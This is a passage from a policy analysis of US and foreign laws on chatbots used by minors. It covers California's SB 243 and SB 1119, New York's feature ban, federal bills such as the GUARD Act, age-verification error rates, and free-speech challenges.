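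The order is also a poor substitute for giving researchers access to individual records. The FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so outsiders can't use it to compare individual users. A state would also need someone who can interpret the answers, and JCOTS notes that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to do so. Researchers could work with individual records inside a secure system, without taking copies away, and link them to health records where families agree. After Character.AI put minors' chats up for sale, families may reasonably want strict legal limits before they consent.

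### The proposed four-year study

The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would direct the Secretary of Health and Human Services to study the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health over four years. Such a study could show much better than existing surveys whether a teenager's chatbot use or distress changed first. To separate causation from confounding, researchers would also need good information on family life and earlier illness, and ideally a randomised trial as part of the study.

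The study's size would determine which harms it could examine. If it followed 10,000 teenagers (an invented figure) for four years, about 2 would be expected to die by suicide, far too few to reveal anything about chatbots. But at the rate in the federal estimate for 2024, about 275 would attempt suicide each year, enough to detect a large difference between groups. Companies would replace their models several times before the study ended, so it should record which version each teenager used and publish results every year.

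The same bill would stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers. It includes some protections, such as crisis referrals and a reminder to take a break after three hours. But if the study found a serious problem in its second year, a state could not pass a stronger rule on those matters, and Congress would have to amend the law. Researchers would also lose the chance to compare states with different rules, which may be the cheapest experiment available.

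## What conditions can the law attach to offering a chatbot to minors?

Before such research is finished, a legislature can let companies offer chatbots to minors on certain conditions instead of barring minors from them altogether. These conditions range from a notice on the screen to official approval before launch. Stricter conditions could prevent more harm, but they only work if somebody can judge whether a chatbot is safe.

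### California's two laws

California passed its first chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. According to JCOTS, Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington have since modelled proposals on it. Most state proposals now share its basic elements, including notices that the chatbot isn't human, referrals to crisis services, extra protection for minors and a long list of exempt products.

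Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its sponsors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that it passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

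| Condition | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | To known minors, and to anyone it might mislead | Repeated in long sessions, in language a child understands |
| Long use | Reminder to known minors every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Talk of suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Also a parental alert or a direct link to a crisis line if danger is imminent |
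| Romance and flattery | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent both |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly report on crisis referrals | Independent audit every two years |
| Lawsuits by users or families | At least $1,000 per violation | Compensation for actual harm |

OpenAI supported SB 1119, although the family of the boy the bill is named after is suing the company. In O'Leary (2026), *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, OpenAI's head of global policy lists the requirements the company strongly supports, such as audits and crisis support. The list does not include the daily time limit or families' right to sue.

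The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion probably applies from January 2027, because California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. In that case, neither law would require break reminders for minors or measures to keep a companion chatbot from sending them sexual images during those six months.

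### Notices and break reminders

A notice that the chatbot is an AI costs a company almost nothing and doesn't limit what the user can do. It is most useful to someone who might mistake the chatbot for a person. Most teenage users in the UK survey already rejected the idea that AI companions can feel, and users who know that a companion has no feelings can still become attached to it.

Break reminders are aimed at very heavy users. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, a reminder after three hours would rarely have appeared. Teenagers who chat for hours every day would see it often, but those who keep reinstalling an app they want to quit probably need more than a reminder. Two bills that Virginia's legislature considered in 2026, HB 635 and SB 796, would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes saying that the chatbot isn't human. More frequent notices reach more users, but users may learn to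 dismiss them without reading.

### Crisis protocols and parental alerts

A crisis protocol has to detect that a user may be suicidal, respond in a set way and, in the most serious cases, involve another person. SB 243 requires a company to refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. That would cover an explicit statement, but the law can't ensure that a model recognises a hint. A chatbot might still miss messages like Sewell Setzer's last ones, or the kind of hints that models in SAFE-Teen often missed even with instructions about young users.

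From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rising number could mean that more users are suicidal, that detection has improved or that the chatbot is raising more false alarms. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal points out.

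If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 adds a requirement to either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Padilla's office describes this as a requirement to notify parents, but the text lets a company choose the crisis line instead. One of the Virginia bills would have gone further and required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours. That deadline is slow for an imminent suicide, and notifying emergency services over a false alarm would be intrusive.

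Alerts may also discourage teenagers from asking for help. Most of those who seek a chatbot's advice tell no one, and some may have chosen a chatbot because it is private. A 15-year-old who expects her mother to hear about the conversation might say nothing, or move to an app that sends no alerts. Some children are also in danger from the parent who would receive the alert.

SB 1119 partly addresses this objection. A company must not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell children with linked accounts in advance that it may alert a parent. The warning is fair to children, though it may itself put some of them off. Reserving alerts for imminent danger is a sensible compromise, because those alerts could save a life, while alerts about ordinary sadness would sacrifice privacy for much less benefit. The alerts also have to work, and none arrived in the Youth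 AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens.

### Limits on design and time

SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. It also covers flattery "disproportionate to the context". Companies can probably meet the romance rule with current technology, since simple instructions prevented most romantic failures in SAFE-Teen. Preventing emotional dependence is harder, because few replies passed that test fully even with the instructions.

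Other limits are default settings. Companies must turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations for minors, and only a parent with a linked account can turn them back on. Memory kept for the child's safety is exempt, so a company can still look for signs of dependence that build up over weeks. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other safeguards. O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and supports long learning projects. That argument is reasonable, but memory also makes a chatbot harder to leave, and OpenAI benefits when users stay.

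The time limits are the most restrictive of the defaults. They would cut very long use directly, which a reminder can't do, but they apply equally to all use. On a general-purpose chatbot, two hours of revision before an exam would use up the same allowance as two hours of role-play. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots but not its competitors', so a teenager can switch to another app. The limits also have no exception for a teenager in crisis when the hour runs out, though the company's crisis protocol would still apply.

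Under these rules, a teenager whose parent never links an account can still use the chatbot, but only with the strictest settings. The CHATBOT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would instead require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. That would give parents more control, but it would shut out teenagers who can't ask for consent, perhaps because they want advice about their parents.

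### Risk assessments and audits

Under SB 1119, a company must assess the risks to children and take measures to reduce them before it launches or substantially changes a companion chatbot that minors may use. It must summarise its evaluations of each type of harm, name the public tests it consulted and justify relying on those tests alone. The company writes the assessment itself and keeps it. JCOTS proposes that companies file their assessments with Virginia's behavioural health department, which would write guidance with companies and independent experts. Officials could then compare products and notice unusually thin assessments.

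By 2029, larger companies operating in California must also pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only "for cause". The public gets a high-level summary. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section because the rules on auditors' independence depend on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect. According to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), California signed two bills on the same day, both setting standards for third-party audits.

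In an audit of this kind, the auditor reports whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and documents the company's own testing, but doesn't have to test the chatbot independently by talking to it as a teenager would. If a company had an excellent written policy on parental alerts but its product sent none, an auditor reading documents might miss the failure. A stronger law would require auditors to run their own simulated-user tests, with scenarios the company hasn't seen.

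### Incident reports

The law can require companies to report serious harms involving their chatbots. One of the two Virginia bills would have given companies 15 days to tell the state's Attorney General about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency they knew to be linked to their chatbot. The other would have required companies to publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents, along with the results of safety tests. The Attorney General could act quickly on a named case, and researchers and parents could use the public catalogue to see which failures recur.

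SB 1119 requires companies to let third parties report incidents to them, and requires the Attorney General to open a public complaints system by 2028. But if a company learns that a child has died because of conversations with its chatbot, it only has to notify a parent and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This is a weakness, because the records will help families who sue but not an authority that never hears of the case.

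A reporting duty also needs a requirement to monitor for serious harm, or a company could avoid reporting by not looking. The drawback would be more surveillance of children's conversations.

### A duty of care

A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm but, unlike the conditions discussed so far, lets them choose the steps. If a child is hurt, a court or regulator decides whether the company did enough. The advantage is that the duty covers new features without being rewritten. A duty adopted in 2023 would have covered memory and voice, which a specific rule written then would not have mentioned.

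Congress is divided over whether to impose a duty of care on online platforms. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that these harms include threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care that covers harms including depression, anxiety and eating disorders. A platform could comply with the House bill by having a sensible policy, even if the policy failed in practice, whereas a duty of care would require it to defend its actual conduct.

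The Senate bill's list of harms includes depression, but researchers don't know whether ordinary chatbot use makes teenagers depressed, so a company could hardly know which steps would prevent it. A cautious company might block every conversation about sadness, which the child-safety practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues thought could do harm. In Liu (2026), *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the bill's duty would let the government treat protected speech as dangerous to minors. A duty confined to physical danger and sexual exploitation would be easier to follow and to defend in court.

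The Senate bill is also mainly about services other than chatbots. Its sponsors say it covers social media, online games, messaging and video streaming, so a legislature that wants a duty of care for stand-alone chatbots would have to write one.

### Approval before launch

SB 1119 lets a company decide for itself that its chatbot is ready, whereas an approval regime would make the company wait for an official to agree. The United States already requires approval for some medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, and the maker of a new kind of device generally has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. These rules cover an app sold as a treatment for depression but usually not one sold as a companion, even if a lonely 15-year-old would use both in the same way.

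California's SB 1119 narrows this gap a little by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company can still offer companionship to a child in California, but it can no longer avoid the FDA by calling therapy companionship.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, whatever the company calls them. Under the draft, providers would have to assess their services' security and report to the authorities, for example when a service reached a million registered users. Because providers would make the assessment themselves, this requirement is closer to a filed risk assessment than to the FDA's review.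 Providers would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

If the law required approval for all chatbots, regulators would need a question that evidence can answer. The FDA can ask whether an app relieves depression, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't designed to treat a particular condition. Requiring proof that it never causes serious harm would be unworkable, because a trial large enough to detect rare harm might not finish before the company replaced the model.

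A regulator could more realistically require a minimum score on a standard simulated-user test. The models in SAFE-Teen differed enough that such a test could keep the worst ones away from minors, but it could not separate models with similar scores. Companies would also train their models to pass it.

### Which products to exempt

SB 243's conditions apply only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, a definition that SB 1119 also uses. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry representatives secured changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and that some analysts think the exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots. ChatGPT is unlikely to be exempt, because people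 use it for many other purposes, and OpenAI's support for SB 1119 suggests that the company expects to comply.

Exempting whole categories of use is still a poor method, because a child can confide in a homework chatbot. JCOTS proposes exempting a product if a risk assessment shows it is safe, or if its structure limits the danger. Its examples of structural limits are a three-hour cap on continuous use and preventing the chatbot from using memory of earlier conversations to resume a relationship. SB 243 already has one exemption of this type, for video game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

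The video game exemption is better designed than JCOTS's examples. A three-hour limit or a lack of memory makes dependence less likely, but a chatbot can still give a suicidal teenager a dangerous answer in the first five minutes. An exemption should therefore cover only the rules on harms that the chatbot's limits make less likely. A chatbot without memory might reasonably be exempt from the rules on dependence, but it should still need a crisis protocol unless it can't discuss suicide.

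### Vague wording, weak enforcement and small companies

Critics say laws like these leave companies unsure what counts as harm. In April 2026, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* that defining harm was among the hardest tasks in the bill. The version it criticised covered "severe or reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm, so even a trivial upset could count if a company could foresee it. The signed law is better because it requires harm to be both severe and foreseeable.

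The word "reasonable" still appears throughout these conditions. Its defenders usually argue that courts have applied it for centuries and that an exact rule is easier to evade. For example, a law that banned particular romantic phrases would miss new ones a model produced. But courts make such words precise by deciding many cases, and chatbot cases have so far tended to settle. Experts don't supply a ready standard either, since the three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they graded the same replies. An agency could clarify the standard by publishing and updating examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies.

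Most states have no such agency. JCOTS warns that without a technical body to write rules and oversee audits, nobody can clarify vague terms, and that attorneys general are often short of staff. High penalties can partly make up for rare enforcement. Under SB 1119, a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, so one that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. Families can also sue under this law when a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis responses, default settings or harmful output. Only public prosecutors can use it to pursue a company for a careless risk assessment.

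Courts could strike down some of these rules on free-speech grounds. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, and notes that users may have a right to receive a chatbot's words. By that reasoning, SB 1119's limits on notifications and session length would probably survive a challenge more easily than its rule against flattery, which depends on what the chatbot writes.

Audits and assessments also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. SB 1119 therefore exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audit requirement until 2032, though not from the other rules. But the exemption covers some of the companies that most need auditing. Nomi and Chub AI, which told the Australian regulator that they had no dedicated safety staff, are almost certainly far below the threshold. It would be better to base the exemption on how many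 minors use a product and what the product can do. A state could limit the burden on small companies by paying for a standard test they could all use.

### Federal bills and the dispute over state laws

Congress had passed no chatbot law by early December 2026. The KIDS Act, a House bill, would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours, according to JCOTS. These are roughly the rules California adopted in 2025 and has since replaced with stricter ones. The bill would also add parental controls for chatbots and, after a compromise in June, would allow states to pass stronger laws.

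The Senate Commerce Committee approved several bills on 5 August 2026, including the Kids Online Safety Act. The CHATBOT Act would require companies to create family accounts and give minors the most protective settings by default, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would also have to notify parents with linked accounts if a child was suicidal, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said in its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

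The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the committee approved the same day, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long companies can keep and use memories of minors' conversations. Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow longer memory for uses such as language learning, while the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, thought unlimited memory too risky. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the committee also removed individuals' right to sue from the bill. EPIC still supports it. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

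The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws in general. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. JCOTS reports that several states then concentrated on minors because the order has an exception for "child safety protections". That exception only limits what the administration's proposed federal law may override. It doesn't apply to the task force or the funding rule, so the federal government could still sue over a state's chatbot law, though suing over a law named after a teenager who died would be politically awkward.

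An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, a federal agency acting under powers that Congress gave it, or a court can. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In June, the White House had offered to support online safety laws for children if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026).

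The leading bill on the subject is now the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three are important conditions for chatbots, but the bill preserves state protections for minors. SB 1119 should therefore survive, unless a court decides that its audit rules regulate developers more than they protect children. In November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law that is more protective than the federal one.

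Somebody would then have to decide which law is more protective, which is often unclear for chatbots. Under the federal CHATBOT Act, a company would have to tell a suicidal teenager's parents if their accounts were linked to the teenager's. Under California's SB 1119, it may connect the teenager to a crisis line instead. The federal rule is stricter on the company, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents may be safer under the California rule.

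## Should minors be barred from companion chatbots, and can they be kept out?

California's SB 1119 lets minors use companion chatbots that meet its conditions. A bill in Congress would instead ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18. California's legislature tried to bar minors from companion chatbots capable of certain harms, and New York has banned a list of chatbot features for minors. Far more teenagers use ChatGPT than any companion app, so each measure's effect depends largely on whether it covers general-purpose chatbots that teenagers treat as friends.

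### A national ban on companion chatbots

Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group of co-sponsors introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May, but Congress had not passed it by early December. The House has instead passed the milder KIDS Act package, which several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

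The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), as amended, would require companies to verify that everyone who uses an AI companion is an adult. When the act took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed an age check. They would also have to repeat the checks periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

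The committee narrowed the bill by requiring age checks only for companion chatbots, rather than for all chatbots as in the original. But it may also have widened the bill by changing the definition of a companion. The original defined a companion as a chatbot "designed to" simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, while the amended definition depends on how the chatbot behaves. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and does at least one of three things: shows lasting affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or social being.

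Under the original wording, OpenAI could have argued that it did not design ChatGPT to be a friend. It would have more trouble arguing that ChatGPT doesn't engage with emotional disclosures, since about one in eight American teenagers uses chatbots for emotional support. It might still argue that comforting a teenager after one bad day does not simulate a "sustained" relationship, but the text doesn't make clear whether an emotional interaction also has to be sustained.

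A company could probably comply by giving minors a version that declines emotional conversations. A distressed child might then get a bare refusal, which child-safety practitioners thought could do harm.

### California's vetoed bill

In September 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The behaviour listed in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) includes encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; offering therapy without professional supervision; having sexual interactions with the child; and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

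The bill defined a companion by its ability to remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. According to the legislature's analysis, this definition includes general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* also quotes his argument that the state cannot prepare young people for a future full of AI by keeping them from using it.

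Newsom's reading of the bill was reasonable. Because a chatbot's replies are partly random, a developer can make a harmful one rare but can't rule it out. In SAFE-Teen, even the best model failed 7.5% of the time when given extra instructions about young users. A company whose model had failed a published test would struggle to argue that the next failure was unforeseeable. A court might have interpreted "capable" more leniently, but a cautious company would probably have excluded minors without waiting for a ruling.

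The bill's opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued, for example, that a weight-loss tip that helps most users might encourage an eating disorder in a user who has not mentioned having one. They also objected to the rule on validation. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports the criticism that this rule would make companies and regulators judges of what is true. The opponents pointed out that a good answer to a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus may take the child's beliefs into account.

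Their claim that the bill would "break" technology shared by adults and children is much weaker. They argue that nobody can separate a chatbot from its model, but companies already put different instructions and filters around the same model for different users. SB 1119, which Newsom signed 11 months later, avoids the main problem by requiring reasonable measures against harmful replies rather than a chatbot incapable of giving them.

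### New York's ban on features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S 9051 on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce the law, helped to write it, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting an earlier version of the bill.

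The law refers to "AI companions", but its text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that users can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That clearly includes ChatGPT. The law exempts customer service and technical assistance chatbots only if they can't discuss anything else, so a homework chatbot that will also talk about a break-up is not exempt.

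Companies can still offer these chatbots to minors if they leave out 12 "unsafe" features. A chatbot must not, for example, suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, promote suicide or disordered eating, or produce sexually explicit content.

Some of the prohibitions could make a chatbot less safe. One bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Such questions are most useful when a teenager only hints at danger, and the models in SAFE-Teen often missed those hints. Another bars the chatbot from using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot is apparently barred from taking that into account on Tuesday. California exempts memory kept for the child's safety, but New York's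 text has no such exception. New York's 2025 law, which requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, remains in force, so the attorney general should use her rulemaking power to explain how the two laws fit together.

The prohibitions also affect some adults, because a company has to withhold the 12 features from every user in New York until it has determined by an acceptable method that the user is an adult. If a 16-year-old fools a proper check, the company is probably not liable, because the law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000, and a court can order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. Levy reports that the penalties could also include shutting the chatbot down.

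| Measure | Status | Does it cover ChatGPT used as a friend? | What could a 15-year-old still use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | A Senate committee approved it in April 2026 | Probably, if it engages with emotional disclosures | A chatbot that avoids emotional conversations |
| AB 1064 | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | Yes, if it remembers the user, asks about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue | A chatbot not foreseeably capable of the listed harms |
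| S 9051 | It takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Any chatbot, without the 12 features |

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking definitions in state laws that would exempt some of their main products.

### Narrower rules in other countries

Australia's rules focus on harmful content rather than companionship. In September 2025, eSafety registered industry codes that were due to apply to companion chatbots from March 2026. The codes require companies to keep minors from sexual content and from material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, using age assurance where a service allows such content.

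Britain's plan to keep minors off sexual chatbots is also limited. Neither it nor the Australian codes would stop a 15-year-old from telling ChatGPT about a bad day at school. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent. The resolution is closer to the GUARD Act but isn't binding.

### How a company can establish a user's age

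JCOTS divides age assurance into three types. One is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth. It costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can easily get past it by entering a false date. New York's law accepts self-declaration only from users who say they are minors.

Age estimation software infers a user's age from a photograph of their face or from behaviour, such as their writing style and the hours when they are online. Users don't have to produce a document, but the result is only a probable age. To infer age from behaviour, the company also has to watch the user for a while, so a child may have many conversations before the software classifies them as a minor.

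Verification relies on a document such as a driving licence, or on someone who has already checked one. The GUARD Act would let chatbot companies use age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if that information came from verified identification. One check could then work for many apps, and the chatbot company would not need to see the document. But a child using a parent's phone may be mistaken for an adult.

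New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must not rely on government identification, but the law's text also lets companies meet this requirement with a method that keeps the user anonymous to them. Companies must delete the age data immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. The GUARD Act would let them keep it as long as reasonably necessary to verify age or comply with the act.

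### The errors in a million age checks

Any check will let some minors in and shut some adults out. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 10% of them are minors, about the same share as among the American accounts in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The true share may be higher, because many children give a false age. The company estimates age from photographs and can choose the threshold. The error rates below are invented to show how that choice works.

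If the company accepts anyone who looks 18 or older, the check passes 15% of minors and blocks 5% of adults. If the company accepts only people who look at least 25, the check passes 1% of minors but blocks 25% of adults, mostly those in their late teens and twenties. The company can also let blocked users show an identity document. Suppose 80% of the blocked adults do so, and 5% of the blocked minors get in with someone else's document.

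| Check | Minors who get in (of 100,000) | Adults shut out (of 900,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Must look 18 or older | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Must look 25 or older | 1,000 | 225,000 |
| Must look 25 or older, or show a document | 5,950 | 45,000 |

The strictest check blocks more than twice as many adults as minors, because most users are adults. Adding a document check cuts the number of excluded adults back to 45,000 and still keeps out more minors than the first check does. But 180,000 adults then have to show identification to use a chatbot.

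The errors are also most common near age 18. Software will rarely mistake a 12-year-old for an adult, but it can't reliably tell someone a month short of 18 from someone a month past it. A ban therefore keeps younger children out more reliably than 17-year-olds, and a vendor can report high accuracy by testing mostly on small children and people in their forties. Legislators should ask for error rates at each age from 13 to 25.

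More minors get past an age check when they can retry it. A minor with a 15% chance of passing has a 39% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Real tries aren't independent, since the software analyzes the same face each time, but a company that allows unlimited attempts will still let in a larger share of minors than its vendor's error rate.

### Why a ban might be justified

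The best argument for barring minors from companion products is that they would lose little. Companions did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the 2025 test of 25 products, and the trial of Replika detected no social benefit for adults. A teenager can use ChatGPT to get information or practise a difficult conversation, and some schools offer chatbots designed to support mental health. A ban limited to products like Character.AI would also affect relatively few teenagers.

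A ban is also easier to enforce than a rule about good replies. A regulator can test a ban by checking whether a 14-year-old can open an account, but testing replies would mean asking psychiatrists to grade thousands of answers, and they might disagree. And a ban doesn't depend on the chatbot recognising a hint that a child is suicidal, which current models often fail to do.

The case for barring minors gets weaker as the definition of a companion chatbot gets broader. The argument that teenagers can find support elsewhere depends on their still being able to talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their feelings. If the GUARD Act covers those conversations too, a teenager could lose both the companion app and its main substitute.

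The test results also don't show that companionship itself made the replies bad, because the companion products differed from the others in more than their purpose. Unlike a ban, a minimum test score would allow a well-designed companion. But no state currently runs such a test, and few of the companion products teenagers use seem likely to pass one.

### Why a ban might do harm

Teenagers who have nobody to confide in could lose more from a ban than those with close friends. Nobody knows how many isolated teenagers benefit from a companion chatbot, so legislators can't weigh this loss precisely, but they shouldn't assume it is zero.

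A ban could also push teenagers towards worse products. Large companies would comply because prosecutors can find them and they have money to lose. An obscure foreign site might not, and a teenager who runs an open-weight model on a home computer faces no age check. Some sites may help users get round a block, as Chub AI did when it suggested that Australians use a VPN. The risk depends on how many teenagers would look for a replacement. Those most attached to a companion, the group that worries legislators most, are probably the most likely to do so.

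Age checks also create sensitive data. JCOTS warns that some state bills may inadvertently require companies to collect more information about minors. Rules on deletion help but may not be enough, since Character.AI made its users a promise about their data before it put their chats up for sale. A check by an app store or an independent service would at least keep identity documents away from the company that stores the conversations.

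Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability, since adults have suffered serious harms too. A ban would restrict a cheerful 17-year-old who writes fantasy stories, but would stop protecting a suicidal girl on her 18th birthday. Legislators still set age limits for alcohol and driving because assessing each person would cost too much. But a compromise is possible with chatbots that isn't possible with alcohol, since a company can change the product for everyone.

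JCOTS proposes starting every user with a version that flatters less, doesn't imitate human feelings and can't have sexual or romantic conversations. Adults who wanted those functions would need an account to switch them on. For minors they would be off by default, though JCOTS would let parents adjust design features to suit a child's stage of development. If only a fifth of the 900,000 adults in the example wanted these functions, and the company checked ages only when someone switched them on, it would check 180,000 adults instead of all 900,000. An adult in crisis would also get the safer version without having to prove their age. The drawback is that adults would have to opt in to legal conversations that many of them enjoy.

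In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) also opposes blanket bans and age verification as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls only help if parents use them, and some parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots.

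On the present evidence, a ban on sexual and romantic role-play with minors is easier to defend than a ban on every emotional conversation. It targets a harm that testers can observe directly, and it still lets lonely teenagers talk to a chatbot about their feelings. A temporary ban on dedicated companion apps is also defensible because they did so badly in tests, provided the law lifts the ban for any company that shows its product responds safely.

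### Does free speech protect a minor's chats?

In the United States, a company could challenge any of these bans under the First Amendment. A court would first have to decide whether the ban restricts anyone's speech. Judge Conway left open whether a model's output is speech, but she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech. A ban could therefore violate users' rights even if a chatbot has none.

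Minors have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It rejected California's studies linking violent games to aggression because they showed correlation rather than cause. Most research on chatbots and teenagers' mental health has the same weakness. A state defending a ban would do better to cite test results and chat logs containing dangerous replies than surveys showing that chatbot users are lonelier.

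States have a stronger legal case when they restrict sexual content. The Supreme Court has long allowed them to keep some sexual material from minors that adults may see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, under a more lenient standard than strict scrutiny. This supports age checks for sexual role-play, but not for non-sexual conversations, such as a chatbot comforting a 15-year-old after an argument.

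Lower courts may be extending the permission for age checks. In June 2026 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, according to Masnick and Gellis in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt. They think the judges gave in to a moral panic, relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated. The ruling makes a chatbot ban look easier to defend than it did after *Brown*, but it binds federal courts in only four states, which don't include New York.

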